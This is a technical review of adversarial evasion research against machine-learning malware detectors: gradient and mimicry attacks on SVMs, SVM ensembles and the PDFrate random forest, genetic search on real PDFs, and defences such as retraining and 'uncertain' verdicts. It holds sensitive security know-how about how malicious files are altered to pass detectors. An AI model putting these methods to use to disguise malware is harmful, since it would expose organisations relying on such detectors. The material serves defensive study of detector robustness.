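An attacker with full knowledge evaded the linear SVM almost every time by adding only 5 to 10 keywords. The gradient of a linear score is the same everywhere, so the attack kept adding the keyword with the most benign weight and would have switched to the next one only after reaching the cap of 100. This is a weakness of count features. With the spam filter's yes/no features, each word could contribute only once, so the attacker had to find new words.

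SVMs with an RBF kernel withstood somewhat larger budgets, but the evasion rate again climbed with the budget. The density term made the attack on the linear SVM less successful for a given budget, because a linear score has no flat regions and the term only diverts the attacker from the shortest route. But it significantly raised the evasion rate against an RBF SVM with γ = 1. Without the density term, the neural networks that Biggio and colleagues also tested looked much more robust than SVMs, largely because the attack got stuck where the networks' scores were flat. The term helped the attack past these flat regions.

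The attacker with limited knowledge knew the features and the type of classifier but not the training data or the trained model. They trained a surrogate on 100 other files, a fifth as many as the real detector had, using the labels that the real detector gave them. Without the density term, the evasion rate was only slightly lower than with full knowledge. *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (2018), a survey of attacks on PDF detectors, reports that adding 30 to 40 keywords evaded most of the classifiers in this setting. Keeping the trained weights secret therefore meant that the attacker had to add some extra keywords, but it did not stop the attack.

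Biggio and colleagues' optimised attack also evaded non-linear SVMs with an RBF kernel. Šrndić and Laskov had tried a simpler attack on another PDF detector, Hidost, adding the features with the most influence on the classifier. According to the survey, this attack had a high chance of evading tree-based versions of Hidost but not an RBF SVM. The difference between the SVM results may be partly due to the features, because the two detectors described PDF files differently, but resisting a simple attack does not show that an SVM would resist an optimised one. The RBF SVM may still be a better choice than a tree ensemble, as *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (2015) measured the smallest successful changes exactly on a digit task and found tree ensembles easier to evade.

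Biggio and colleagues altered only rows of counts and did not build the corresponding files. They allowed counts only to increase, which makes such files plausible, but they did not confirm that the files would still work.

They suggested that a defender could fit the boundary more tightly around the benign files, so that empty regions count as malicious. An attacker would then have to imitate benign files closely, which may be impossible for a file that must also contain working malware. They expected the tighter boundary to raise the FPR, since unusual benign files would also fall outside it.

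### What regularisation protects against

SVM training already includes a form of protection. It penalises large weights, which is known as regularisation and is usually used to prevent overfitting. In *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008) proved that this penalty is also exactly equivalent to training the SVM to withstand altered rows. The infinity-norm SVM in the spam case relies on this equivalence.

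An SVM measures its training error with the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y·g(x)), where y is +1 for malicious rows and −1 for benign ones. The loss is zero for rows that are on the correct side with room to spare, and it grows steadily as a row moves the wrong way. Imagine an opponent who may shift the training rows before the SVM learns from them, as long as the sizes of all the shifts add up to no more than c. For a linear SVM, Xu and colleagues proved that

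worst total loss after the shifts = total loss without shifts + c‖w‖

provided that no linear boundary separates the training data perfectly. The norm of w is the dual of the one that measures the shifts.

A shift of a given size can raise a row's loss by at most that size times ‖w‖, so all the shifts together can add at most c‖w‖. The opponent can reach this limit because the data are not separable, which means at least one row is on the wrong side of the boundary and already has a positive loss. Shifting that row by the full amount c in the worst direction adds exactly c‖w‖. The worst-case loss therefore equals the regularised loss (the original loss plus c‖w‖) for every boundary, so the same boundary minimises both. Standard SVMs penalise the square of ‖w‖, which is equivalent with a different value of c.

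But the imagined opponent is much weaker than the PDF attacker. With 500 training rows and c = 10, the opponent can move one row by 10 or all of them by 0.02 each, whereas a real attacker can move every malicious row by the full d_max. Covering 500 separate shifts of 10 with a shared budget would take c = 5,000. A penalty that large would push the weights towards zero and leave the SVM little ability to separate the classes. Xu and colleagues regarded penalties that grow with the number of rows as too conservative.

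The equivalence also concerns the loss on training rows, not the detection rate on new malicious rows, and even the lowest possible worst-case loss can be high. It assumes that rows can shift equally far in opposite directions, but the PDF attack could only increase keyword counts.

For an RBF SVM the bounded shifts take place in a different space. The kernel implicitly maps each row to a point in a space with many more dimensions, where the boundary is flat. A change of L2 length r to the original row moves its point by

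√(2 − 2 exp(−γr²))

One extra keyword moves a file by 0.44 in the RBF kernel's space if γ = 0.1 and by 1.12 if γ = 1, so the same protection in that space covers a smaller change in keyword counts when γ is larger. Xu and colleagues showed that, under mild conditions, robustness in the kernel's space implies some robustness to changes in the original keyword counts. But RBF kernels can always separate the training data, so the penalised loss no longer equals the worst-case loss and is only an upper limit on it.

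In the PDF experiment, the standard penalty on the weights did little to protect the linear SVM from evasion. A smaller C gives this penalty more influence, but adding 5 to 10 keywords was enough to evade the SVM at every value of C that Biggio and colleagues tried.

### A hundred SVMs, sampled by row or by feature

Smutz and Stavrou hoped to detect evasion by looking for disagreement among an ensemble's classifiers. They had developed the idea on PDFrate, a PDF malware detector based on a random forest, and wanted to know if it also worked with SVMs. Their ensembles returned "uncertain" when between 25% and 75% of the classifiers voted malicious.

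Smutz and Stavrou used two sets of 100 attack files. In both, the attacker knew PDFrate's features and had run the gradient attack with its density term against a single SVM. The attacker had trained that SVM on substitute data for one set and on PDFrate's actual training data for the other. The attack worked very well on a single SVM that Smutz and Stavrou trained themselves, which gave the attack files an average 8.9% probability of being malicious.

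They then trained ensembles of 100 SVMs, varying the share of the training rows and the share of the features that each member received. An attack file counted as a success for the defender if the ensemble called it malicious or uncertain. For unaltered files, uncertain answers appear to have counted as errors. The table gives the number of correct results out of 100:

| Each SVM trained on | Unaltered malicious | Unaltered benign | Attack, substitute data | Attack, actual training data |
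|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% of rows, all features | 86 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 25% of rows, all features | 87 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 50% of rows, all features | 92 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| All rows, all features | 98 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| All rows, 5% of features | 100 | 2 | 100 | 99 |
| All rows, 7.5% of features | 99 | 41 | 100 | 100 |
| All rows, 10% of features | 98 | 93 | 99 | 92 |
| All rows, 12.5% of features | 98 | 94 | 5 | 1 |

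With row sampling, the ensemble caught none of the attack files at any sample size and became worse at recognising unaltered malware. Smutz and Stavrou wrote that, "to our amazement", the full training set always gave the best results. They suggested that their training data might not have been varied enough for row sampling to help.

Sampling features worked much better, but only the ensemble that gave each member 10% of the features did well on both attack and benign files. With 5%, the ensemble caught almost every attack file but failed to recognise 98 of the 100 benign files as benign. With 12.5%, it handled benign files well but missed nearly every attack.

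A defender without the attack files would have had trouble finding that setting. On unaltered files, the ensemble with 12.5% of the features did as well on malware as the one with 10%, and slightly better on benign files. Tuning on clean data would therefore have slightly favored 12.5%, which caught only 5 and 1 of the attack files.

Smutz and Stavrou also broke down the votes of the best ensemble:

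| Files | Benign | Uncertain, leaning benign | Uncertain, leaning malicious | Malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered malicious | 0 | 0 | 2 | 98 |
| Unaltered benign | 93 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Attack, substitute data | 3 | 97 | 0 | 0 |
| Attack, actual training data | 8 | 91 | 1 | 0 |

The successes here total 97 and 92 instead of 99 and 92, a small discrepancy that Smutz and Stavrou did not explain. More importantly, the ensemble did not classify any attack file as malicious. All of its successes were uncertain results, and all but one leaned towards benign. Under an ordinary majority vote, it would have caught none of the files in the first attack and one in the second.

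The attack therefore still made a majority of the members vote benign. Feature sampling kept enough malicious votes to distinguish the files from most benign ones, and the "uncertain" label relied on this difference. Treating uncertain files as alarms is equivalent to lowering the threshold from a vote share of 50% to just above 25%. In this test, that would have raised the FPR from 0% to 7%. At that rate, a mail gateway would flag 6,930 of 99,000 benign PDFs, though an estimate from 100 files is rough. Smutz and Stavrou intended uncertain files to go to a slower second check, which is practical only if there are few of them.

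The comparison between row and feature sampling is also confounded by a difference in FPR, which was lower for the row-sampled ensembles because they gave no uncertain answers on benign files. A lower threshold might have caught some attack files for them too if a few members had voted malicious, but not if every member had voted benign. The published counts do not distinguish these cases.

Smutz and Stavrou (2015), in *Discerning Machine Learning Degradation via Ensemble Classifier Mutual Agreement Analysis*, had already reported the same counts, so the two publications describe the same experiment.

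### Why resampled SVMs make the same mistakes

SVM training minimises a penalty plus the total loss over the training rows. In a large random sample, the average loss for any given boundary is close to the average over all the rows. Each member of the ensemble therefore minimises almost the same function and finds almost the same boundary. Losing a few support vectors seldom changes this, because similar rows can take their place. This makes SVMs stable learners, the kind that Breiman found bagging could not improve.

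For linear SVMs, a short calculation shows how far an attack on one carries over to another. Suppose the attacker moves a row a distance D along the direction that lowers the score of an SVM with weights w fastest. The score of another SVM, with weights v, then falls by

D × |v| × cos θ

where θ is the angle between the two weight vectors. An attack aimed directly at the second SVM would lower its score by D × |v|, so cos θ is the fraction of the attack's effect that transfers. Two SVMs trained on different halves of a large table might have a cosine of 0.98, and an attack on one would then be 98% as effective on the other. Since the attack pushes the row well past the first boundary, it will usually cross the second as well.

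With feature sampling the angle is much wider. Suppose the original SVM's weights are all equal in magnitude, and a member trained on 10% of the features keeps the same proportions among their weights. The cosine is then √0.1, or about 0.32, and the attacker would need to move the row about three times as far as in an attack aimed at that member. Two such members share about 10% of their features, so the cosine between them is about 0.1. Real members would depart from this pattern, because an SVM that lacks some features changes the weights of the others to compensate.

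Correlation also limits what an ensemble gains from having more members. If the errors in the members' scores have variance σ² and every pair has correlation ρ, the average of L members has an error variance of

σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/L)

Averaging the scores of 100 SVMs reduces the variance by only 5% if the correlation between them is 0.95, compared with 89% if it is 0.1. Averaging or voting removes differences among the SVMs. An evasion attack is harder to remove this way than random error because it exploits what the SVMs have in common and pushes all their scores in the same direction.

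Smutz and Stavrou offered a similar explanation. When a file is unlike the training data, a classifier has to extrapolate, and ensemble members with different features extrapolate differently. An attacker can evade one SVM by imitating benign files in some of the features, but must imitate them more completely to evade many SVMs that each use a small set of features.

This alone does not explain why the results collapsed between 10% and 12.5% of the features. The cut-off for "uncertain" may be responsible. Suppose, for illustration, that an attack alters 13 features and a member keeps voting malicious only if it uses none of them. With 10% of the features per member, about 0.9¹³, or 25.4%, of the members keep their votes and the file counts as uncertain. With 12.5%, only about 0.875¹³, or 17.6%, do, and the file passes as benign. A small change in the members can thus move a whole group of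 similar attack files across a fixed threshold.

The spam results were less one-sided. Row sampling did better on word features and feature sampling did better on SpamAssassin's rules, so neither method is reliably better for every set of features. A method's success depends on whether it gives the ensemble's members different weaknesses, and on PDFrate's features only feature sampling did.

### Attacks aimed at the ensemble

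Smutz and Stavrou tested the ensembles only against attacks aimed at a single SVM. An adaptive attacker would know about the 100 members and the 25% cut-off and would keep changing the file until more than three quarters of the members classified it as benign.

Smutz and Stavrou argued that a gradient attack on such an ensemble is infeasible because there is no longer "a single predictable decision boundary to attack". But an attacker who knows the members could work with their scores instead of their votes. The average score

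(1/L) Σⱼ gⱼ(x)

is smooth whenever the members' scores are smooth, and its gradient is the average of their gradients. The attacker could descend it with the same density term and check the votes along the way. Since most attack files already had between 50% and 75% of the votes on their side, the remaining distance may be short. That is a prediction, which only a test against the ensemble could confirm. Smutz and Stavrou themselves allowed that new attacks on randomised ensembles might be found.

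Smutz and Stavrou took the files for the gradient attack from a framework that targeted one SVM. The attack completely evaded their ensembles with row sampling, but the best ensemble with feature sampling classified 97 and 92 of the 100 files as uncertain. Their description and counts therefore do not support the account in *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection*, which says the attack was run directly against the SVM ensemble and evaded it completely.

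Attackers can also search without gradients. In *Automatically Evading Classifiers*, Xu, Qi and Evans (2016) repeatedly altered malicious PDFs at random, searching for variants that a detector classified as benign but that still behaved maliciously. According to the survey, this was very effective against both PDFrate and Hidost. The method needs many queries and has to run each candidate in a test environment, but it does not require a smooth score. It could also target an ensemble of SVMs by using the ensemble's vote share as the score.

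Later results for SVM ensembles have been less favourable than Smutz and Stavrou's. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensemble Classifiers by Diversified Feature Selection* (2024) cites a finding by Zhang and colleagues that, in practical settings, an ensemble of SVMs can be easier to evade than a single SVM. One proposed reason is that an attacker may need little training data to copy a conventional ensemble's boundary closely, which makes attacks on the copy more likely to transfer to the original. Averaging may smooth out the peculiarities that make a classifier hard to imitate. Biggio and colleagues had already suggested that attackers could use bagging or the random subspace method to build better surrogates.

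The 2024 work proposes a different kind of SVM ensemble. It selects features one at a time, choosing each to balance accuracy on clean data against the size of the change needed for evasion. It trains a new SVM after each selection, then draws a random group of these SVMs to vote on every new row. In tests on spam, malware and handwritten digits, the method significantly improved robustness. However, each SVM uses all the features of the one before it, so the earliest features appear in every member. If an attacker finds an easy way to change one of those, choosing members at random does not remove the weakness. The defence then depends on how well the selection procedure identified features that are hard to exploit.

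## A deployed random forest: the PDFrate malware detector

PDFrate, whose features Smutz and Stavrou used in their 100 SVMs, is a random forest. Some organisations ran it in their intrusion detection systems. Anyone could also submit a PDF to its website and get a score, so outside researchers could test their attacks on a working detector instead of one they had trained themselves.

### How PDFrate scores a file

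PDFrate represents each PDF with 202 features. Some describe the file's structure, such as the number of fonts, pages and JavaScript keywords and where they occur. Others describe its metadata, such as the creation date or the number of lower-case letters in the author's name. The forest has 1,000 trees and considers just over 40 randomly drawn features at each split. A file's score is the fraction of trees that classify it as malicious.

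Many of the features depend on one another. For example, a longer author name makes the file larger, which shifts the relative positions of keywords elsewhere in the file. This redundancy adds little accuracy, and Smutz and Stavrou saw no improvement beyond about 130 features. But the redundancy hinders an attacker, who can't easily change one feature without disturbing others.

The website offered forests trained on different data. The Contagio forest learned from a public set of 10,000 files, half of them malicious. The University forest learned from more than 100,000 files, which its developers did not list publicly.

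### Four levels of knowledge

Šrndić and Laskov (2014), in *Practical Evasion of a Learning-Based Classifier*, attacked the Contagio forest through the website. They simulated four attackers, each of whom built a surrogate from what they knew:

| The attacker knows | Surrogate | Surrogate's training data |
|---|---|---|
| Features | SVM | 10,000 other files |
| Features and type of classifier | Random forest | 10,000 other files |
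| Features and training data | SVM | The Contagio set |
| All three | Random forest | The Contagio set |

Even the best-informed attacker knew only the 135 of PDFrate's 202 features that its documentation described. Šrndić and Laskov could directly change 68 of those, 35 of which they could increase or decrease and 33 of which they could only increase.

The attackers mainly used a mimicry attack. For each malicious row, they picked 30 benign rows and copied the benign values into the features they could change. They scored the 30 results on the surrogate and submitted only the most successful one to PDFrate. The two attackers with an SVM surrogate could also use the gradient attack with its density term.

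These attacks often aimed for feature values that no real file could have. In one example, the gradient attack called for a file size of −426,760 bytes and an author's name that had a length of zero but contained 11 characters. The file that Šrndić and Laskov produced had 26,782 bytes and an 11-character name. Their results describe realisable attacks because they scored the real files rather than the ideal feature values, and used a separate analysis tool to check that the files were still malicious.

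All 100 malicious test files came from the forest's training data, which should have made them harder to disguise. Before the attacks, 97 of them scored 100%. The mimicry attack lowered the median score to 42% when the attacker knew only the features, 37% when they also knew the type of classifier, and 28% when they had full knowledge. The gradient attack lowered it to 34% when the attacker knew only the features and 29% when they also had the training data.

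Full knowledge thus lowered the attacker's best median score only from 34% to 28%. Keeping the training data secret did make the outcome harder for the attacker to predict. When the surrogate forest was trained on other files, the mimicry files had a median score of 18% on the surrogate but 37% on PDFrate. When it was trained on PDFrate's own training data, the medians were 29% on the surrogate and 28% on PDFrate.

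To measure detection, Šrndić and Laskov added 1,051 benign files that the forest had not trained on. Detection fell steeply at false-positive rates below 0.5%, where a practical detector would have to operate. They report that the full-knowledge attack caused a false-positive rate of 7%. The attack cannot have changed the scores of benign files, so this is presumably the rate at a threshold low enough to catch the altered malicious files.

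### Training on the expected attack

PDFrate's developers had anticipated evasion and proposed a defence. They assumed an attacker would replace the most informative features of a malicious row with random values typical of benign files, so they altered some of the malicious training rows in the same way and kept the malicious label.

Šrndić and Laskov confirmed that this defense worked against the imagined attack, but the retrained forest's accuracy fell below 10% against their own mimicry attack. Adding mimicry examples to the training data restored its resistance, but a defender would have to know in advance which attack to expect.

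The attack the developers had imagined was also impractical. It did great damage when Šrndić and Laskov edited the feature values directly, but very little when they built the corresponding files. In those files, they could change only five of the ten most important features, and each change also altered other features. The developers had protected the forest against this attack but left it exposed to a different one that worked on real files.

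### The "uncertain" verdict

Smutz and Stavrou repeated the attacks and counted how many of the 100 files fell into each quarter of the scoring range:

| Attack on the Contagio forest | 0–25% | 25–50% | 50–75% | 75–100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Mimicry, features known | 2 | 70 | 26 | 2 |
| Mimicry, features and classifier type known | 7 | 78 | 15 | 0 |
| Mimicry, features and training data known | 10 | 64 | 26 | 0 |
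| Mimicry, all three known | 33 | 62 | 5 | 0 |
| Gradient attack, features known | 7 | 92 | 1 | 0 |
| Gradient attack, features and training data known | 4 | 95 | 0 | 1 |

With a threshold of 50%, the forest would have missed 95 of the 100 files under full-knowledge mimicry. It would have missed 99 under either gradient attack, even though the attacker had optimised those files against an SVM. The forest's score is piecewise constant, so an attacker cannot use its gradient directly, but this gave little protection against a transfer attack.

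Most of the altered files nevertheless kept a substantial minority of malicious votes. With full knowledge, 33 files scored below 25%, and the other 67 scored between 25% and 75%, a range that few ordinary files reach. To identify such files, Smutz and Stavrou measured the agreement among the trees:

A = 2|v − 0.5|

Here v is the vote share. If 80% of the trees vote malicious, A is 0.6, the share of votes left after each benign vote cancels a malicious one. A is 1 when the trees are unanimous and 0 when they are evenly split. The detector returns "uncertain" if A is below 0.5, which corresponds to a vote share between 25% and 75%, the same range as for the SVM ensembles.

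Like the SVMs trained on different features, the trees disagree because they extrapolate differently to unfamiliar files. In the 2016 version of their work, Smutz and Stavrou compared 25 of the trees across nine attacks. Nearly all did better than average against some attacks and worse against others. No tree was consistently strong, so the defender could not simply keep the best ones.

### What the verdict changes on ordinary files

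Smutz and Stavrou tested the University forest on 12,000 files uploaded to VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many antivirus programs. Half counted as malicious because at least three programs had flagged them. The uncertain verdict cut the FPR from 0.22% to 0.08% and missed detections from 3.57% to 1.58%, but left 3.68% of the files undecided.

These figures count an uncertain file as neither a false alarm nor a miss, but somebody still has to decide what to do with it. The published counts show what would happen without a second check:

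| Treatment of files scoring 25–75% | FPR | Missed malicious files |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary majority vote | 0.22% | 3.57% |
| Left undecided | 0.08% | 1.58% |
| All treated as malicious | 2.75% | 1.58% |
| All treated as benign | 0.08% | 6.28% |

Compared with a majority vote, blocking every uncertain file would catch more malware but raise the FPR more than twelvefold, while letting them all through would miss more malware. The improvement in both error rates therefore depends on a reliable second check. A majority vote would have classified 314 of the 442 uncertain files correctly, so most of the checking would go to files that the forest had already classified correctly.

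The uncertain verdict reduced errors more for the older Contagio forest, but it also left a much larger share of files undecided (18.9%). Missed detections fell from 34.8% to 14.0% and the FPR from 1.37% to 0.17%. This forest was trained on about a tenth as many files as the University forest, and those files were nearly three years older. Smutz and Stavrou suggested using the share of uncertain files to monitor a detector's accuracy without labelled data. That share was close to the true error rate of 18.1% for the Contagio forest, but nearly twice the true rate of 1.9% for the University forest. The method also fails when attack files score low enough for the trees to agree that they are benign.

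### What it changes under attack

The uncertain verdict helped most when Smutz and Stavrou ran the full-knowledge mimicry files against the University forest. A majority vote missed 84% of these files. With the uncertain verdict, the forest labelled 7% benign, 92% uncertain and 1% malicious, so most of the files it no longer missed still need a second check. The attacker had built the files against the Contagio forest and did not know the University forest's training data.

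A narrower uncertain range reduces the work but lets more attacks through:

| Scores called uncertain | Attack files labelled benign | VirusTotal files undecided |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 0% |
| 40–60% | 31% | 0.92% |
| 35–65% | 12% | 1.88% |
| 25–75% | 7% | 3.68% |
| 10–90% | 0% | 22.6% |

The best range depends on the attack files' scores. These clustered between 25% and 50% because Šrndić and Laskov could change only a third of the features and tried only 30 benign models for each file. An attacker who could change more features or try more models might push many of the scores below 25%.

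Smutz and Stavrou also estimated the workload of checking uncertain files, using 100,000 PDFs from a real network, 273 of them malicious. The University forest labeled 455 files uncertain, all of them benign. Checking them at ten minutes each would take about 76 hours, but false alarms would fall from 150 to 55. The Contagio forest labeled 1,630 files uncertain, including 19 malicious ones that a majority vote would have detected anyway.

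Checked files can be useful for retraining. From a separate set of 10,000 network files, Smutz and Stavrou took the 200 that scored above 25%, labelled them correctly and added them to the Contagio training data. The number of benign files classified as uncertain then fell from 1,611 to 209, close to the 182 they got by adding all 10,000. However, the scores of 14 malicious files fell from above 50% to between 25% and 50%. Smutz and Stavrou considered this harmless because the files remained uncertain, but a majority vote would now miss them.

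Their test on Android apps shows why the FPR matters in such comparisons. They trained a random forest without one family of malware, tested it on that family, and repeated this for each family. On average, the forest called 83.4% of the unfamiliar malware uncertain or malicious, while a linear SVM detected 50.6%. But in tests on ordinary apps, the forest also called about 4.9% of the benign ones uncertain or malicious, while the SVM's FPR was 1%. Some of the forest's advantage therefore came from flagging more apps of every kind.

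### Malware hidden in a benign file

Mimicry makes a malicious file look more benign. Maiorca and colleagues reversed the approach and put malicious content into a benign file while changing its structure as little as possible. Smutz and Stavrou tested 100 files of each of three types:

| Hidden content | Contagio forest: benign / uncertain / malicious | University forest: benign / uncertain / malicious |
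|---|---|---|
| A complete malicious PDF | 93 / 7 / 0 | 81 / 19 / 0 |
| A malicious program | 77 / 23 / 0 | 0 / 20 / 80 |
| A malicious script | 30 / 70 / 0 | 0 / 77 / 23 |

Better training data helped greatly with hidden programs and scripts, but much less with hidden PDFs, because PDFrate's feature extractor did not analyze the part of the file that contained them. The resulting feature vector described little more than the benign outer file, so the trees' benign votes were correct for the features they received. Adding trees or changing the voting rule cannot recover the missing information.

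When Smutz and Stavrou extracted the hidden PDF and scored it separately, it scored 97.6% on the Contagio forest and 100% on the University forest. They noted that organisations usually run PDFrate inside a larger system that unpacks embedded files, so the website may have been easier to evade than a full installation.

### A search guided by the score

Xu, Qi and Evans used a genetic search that needs no surrogate and no detailed knowledge of the features. It alters malicious files at random, keeps the versions that score lowest and still behave maliciously, and alters those again. They ran it on a local copy of PDFrate with the 135 documented features and the Contagio training data. The search found versions that evaded the forest for all 500 malicious files they tried, in an average of 16 minutes each on one desktop computer.

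A single change was enough for 162 files to evade detection, though one change to a file can alter many features. In one case, the number of fonts rose from 0 to 70 and the number of objects from 11 to 230, and the share of votes for "malicious" fell from 99.8% to 43%. The forest had learned to treat a lack of fonts as a sign of malware because the malicious training files seldom contained text. A malicious file can include fonts and still work, so an attacker can add them freely.

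Xu and colleagues also measured the effect of the font count alone. Changing only this feature in the original row lowered the score by 11 percentage points. Restoring only this feature in the evasive row raised the score by 39 points, enough for PDFrate to classify the file as malicious again. The font count therefore mattered much more once other features had changed too, so a forest that resists each of several changes separately can still fail when an attacker combines them.

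The search stopped as soon as a file scored below 50%, so its perfect success rate applies to a detector that decides by majority vote. Smutz and Stavrou's rule would have labeled the file that scored 43% as uncertain. An adaptive attacker could continue the search until the score fell below 25%, but Xu and colleagues did not measure how often that would work or how long it would take.

They suggested that hiding the scores, or adding noise to them, might make the search infeasible. Later attacks have worked using only the detector's verdicts, nor does hiding the scores prevent transfer attacks. For 388 of the 500 files, versions that evaded Hidost, the SVM detector based on document structure, also evaded PDFrate. Versions made to evade PDFrate also evaded Hidost for only two files. Tong, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks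 Using Conserved Features*, later found a bug in how the search computed Hidost's features. After they corrected it, the search evaded that version of Hidost for 84% of files instead of 100%. The bug may also have affected the transfer figures.

### Defences against realisable attacks

Tong and colleagues asked whether a defender can train on altered feature vectors or needs real altered files. Altering feature vectors is faster than building files, but it may produce vectors that no real file could have. They used only SVMs with an RBF kernel, including two with PDFrate's features, so their results do not show how well the same training would protect a random forest.

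They attacked each detector, added the successful rows to its training data as malicious, retrained it and repeated the process. One version used the genetic search on real files. The other changed features directly, looking for a low score at a small distance from the original row. The table shows the percentage of 100 test files for which a new genetic search failed to evade the detector:

| SVM detector | Before retraining | Retrained on real files | Retrained on altered rows |
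|---|---|---|---|
| PDFrate's features, numerical | 2% | 96% | 100% |
| PDFrate's features, yes/no | 100% | not needed | 100% |
| Hidost, older version | 16% | 96% | 62% |
| Hidost, newer version | 2% | 98% | 70% |

Tong and colleagues were surprised to find that reducing each PDFrate feature to whether or not it was zero stopped the evasion search completely, with no retraining. This is probably because raising a count from 5 to 50 no longer changes the classifier's input.

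However, the detectors retrained on real files did not resist other attacks well. MalGAN, which uses a neural network to choose features to add, evaded most of these detectors every time. A stronger version of Šrndić and Laskov's mimicry attack also evaded the SVM with PDFrate's numerical features in most cases. Like the developers' original defence, training on a realisable attack protected mainly against that attack.

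Training on altered rows protected against a wider range of attacks when Tong and colleagues stopped the simulated attack from altering "conserved" features. Changing one of these features alone breaks the malware. With this restriction, resistance to the genetic search rose from 62% to 87% for the older Hidost and from 70% to 100% for the newer one. Both also resisted MalGAN every time. The restriction probably helps because the SVM no longer has to defend against rows that no working malicious file could produce.

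An SVM that used only the conserved features resisted the genetic search, but it made too many errors on ordinary files, and an attack designed to disguise those features evaded it every time. An SVM that used all of PDFrate's yes/no features and was trained with the restriction resisted that attack for 98% of files.

Retraining on altered rows also worsened performance on ordinary files. The AUC of the SVM with PDFrate's numerical features fell from above 99.9% to slightly below 99%. Most of the loss was at false-positive rates below 1.5%, the range that matters most for a mail gateway.

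Other researchers have tried to prove that a detector withstands every change within a set limit, instead of testing it against particular attacks. *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (2019) reports such guarantees for 99.68% of files under limited insertions and 85.28% under limited deletions, with a false positive rate of 0.56%.

More recent work has concentrated on the features. *VAPD*, by Liu, Ming and colleagues, reports that minor modifications still evade existing PDF classifiers, and proposes a detector that looks for anomalies instead. *Evasion-Resistant PDF Malware Detection Using Statistical Byte-Level Features* (2026) describes keyword features like PDFrate's as "fundamentally vulnerable" to changes that leave a file's behaviour intact. It replaces them with statistics of the file's raw and decoded bytes, which would let a detector use some of the content that PDFrate's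 extractor missed.

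## The smallest change that fools a random forest

Suppose a random forest has three trees, each with a single test on one of two features that run from 0 to 1:

- Tree A votes malicious if x₁ is above 0.50.
- Tree B votes malicious if x₁ is above 0.52.
- Tree C votes malicious if x₂ is above 0.30.

All three trees classify the row (0.55, 0.90) as malicious, but lowering x₁ by 0.05 flips trees A and B, so the majority vote becomes benign. Only two trees classify the row (0.90, 0.20) as malicious, yet the attacker has to lower x₁ by 0.38 to flip one of them. The vote share can therefore be a poor guide to a row's distance from the boundary.

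None of the attacks on PDFrate looked for the smallest change that would work. Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph did this for tree ensembles in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*. Given a classifier c and a row x, they look for the row x′ that

minimises d(x, x′), subject to c(x′) ≠ c(x)

Biggio and colleagues' attack on SVMs fixed the budget and minimised the score. Here the attacker looks for the smallest budget that changes the label. The solution shows whether evasion is possible at any given budget, because if the nearest evading row is 0.05 away, no attack with a smaller budget can succeed. The share of detected malicious rows that an ideal attacker can disguise with a given budget is therefore the share whose nearest evading row lies within that budget.

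### Why the problem is hard in general

A forest's score is constant within each box that its thresholds cut out of the feature space, so in principle checking every box would find the smallest change that fools it. But 80 trees with 100 leaves each have 100⁸⁰ combinations of leaves. Most of these are impossible because their leaves require conflicting feature values, but there may still be far too many left to check.

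Kantchelian and colleagues proved that even a simpler question is NP-complete: does any row at all give the ensemble a positive score? Their proof translates 3-SAT, a standard hard problem, into a tree ensemble. A 3-SAT problem is a list of clauses such as "a or not-b or c", and the task is to find values of true and false for the variables that satisfy every clause. The translation has three steps:

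1. Give each variable a feature, and read values above 0.5 as true.
2. Turn each of the m clauses into a tree that tests the clause's three variables.
3. In each tree, exactly one path makes the clause false. Give the leaf at the end of that path the value −m and every other leaf the value 1.

If a row satisfies every clause, the trees' outputs sum to m. If it leaves a clause false, the tree for that clause contributes −m and the others contribute at most m − 1, so the total is −1 or less. Finding a row with a positive score therefore solves the 3-SAT problem.

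A small change extends the argument to an ordinary majority vote, which has no leaves worth −m. Each clause's tree votes malicious when the clause is true, and m − 1 additional trees always vote benign. The malicious votes then form a majority only if all m clauses are true.

Unless P = NP, no algorithm can solve this problem quickly for every forest. That gives a real detector little protection, because the proof concerns the worst case. An attacker usually has some benign rows to start from, and so already knows the answer to the simpler question. Kantchelian and colleagues pointed out that ensembles trained on data may be much easier to evade than ones built from 3-SAT clauses.

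### An exact search

Their exact method is a mixed-integer linear program. Such a program minimises a weighted sum of variables under linear constraints, with some of the variables restricted to whole numbers. They illustrate it with a single tree and two features, here called u and v. The tree first tests whether u < 2. If so, it tests whether u < 1, and otherwise whether v < 1. The starting row is u = 0, v = 3:

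| Leaf | Rows that reach it | Value | Features changed | Squared L2 distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | u < 1 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 ≤ u < 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | u ≥ 2, v < 1 | −1 | 2 | 8 |
| 4 | u ≥ 2, v ≥ 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |

The starting row reaches leaf 1 and has a negative score, so the task is to find the nearest row with a score of at least 0. (For a malicious row with a positive score, the inequality is reversed.) With one tree, the table gives the answer, which is to raise u from 0 to 1 so that the row reaches leaf 2.

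The program finds the same answer without listing every case:

1. The split variables p₀, p₁ and p₂ stand for the tests u < 2, u < 1 and v < 1. Each is 1 if its test is true and 0 if it is false.
2. The leaf variables l₁ to l₄ mark the leaf that the row reaches. One of them is 1 and the rest are 0.
3. Consistency constraints rule out impossible combinations. Any u below 1 is also below 2, so p₁ ≤ p₀. The row reaches exactly one leaf, so l₁ + l₂ + l₃ + l₄ = 1. The leaf must also agree with the tests: l₁ + l₂ = p₀ = 1 − (l₃ + l₄), l₁ ≤ p₁ ≤ 1 − l₂, and l₃ ≤ p₂ ≤ 1 − l₄.
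4. The label must flip: −2l₁ + l₂ − l₃ + 2l₄ ≥ 0.
5. The objective is the distance. For the number of changed features it is 1 − p₁ + p₂, and for the squared L2 distance it is 4 − 3p₀ − p₁ + 4p₂.

Leaf 2 has p₀ = 1 and p₁ = p₂ = 0, which gives one changed feature and a squared distance of 1. Leaf 4 also needs one changed feature but has a squared distance of 4, so only the second objective distinguishes between them. (The paper's figure caption gives leaf 3 a value of 1, while its constraint uses −1. The answer is the same either way.)

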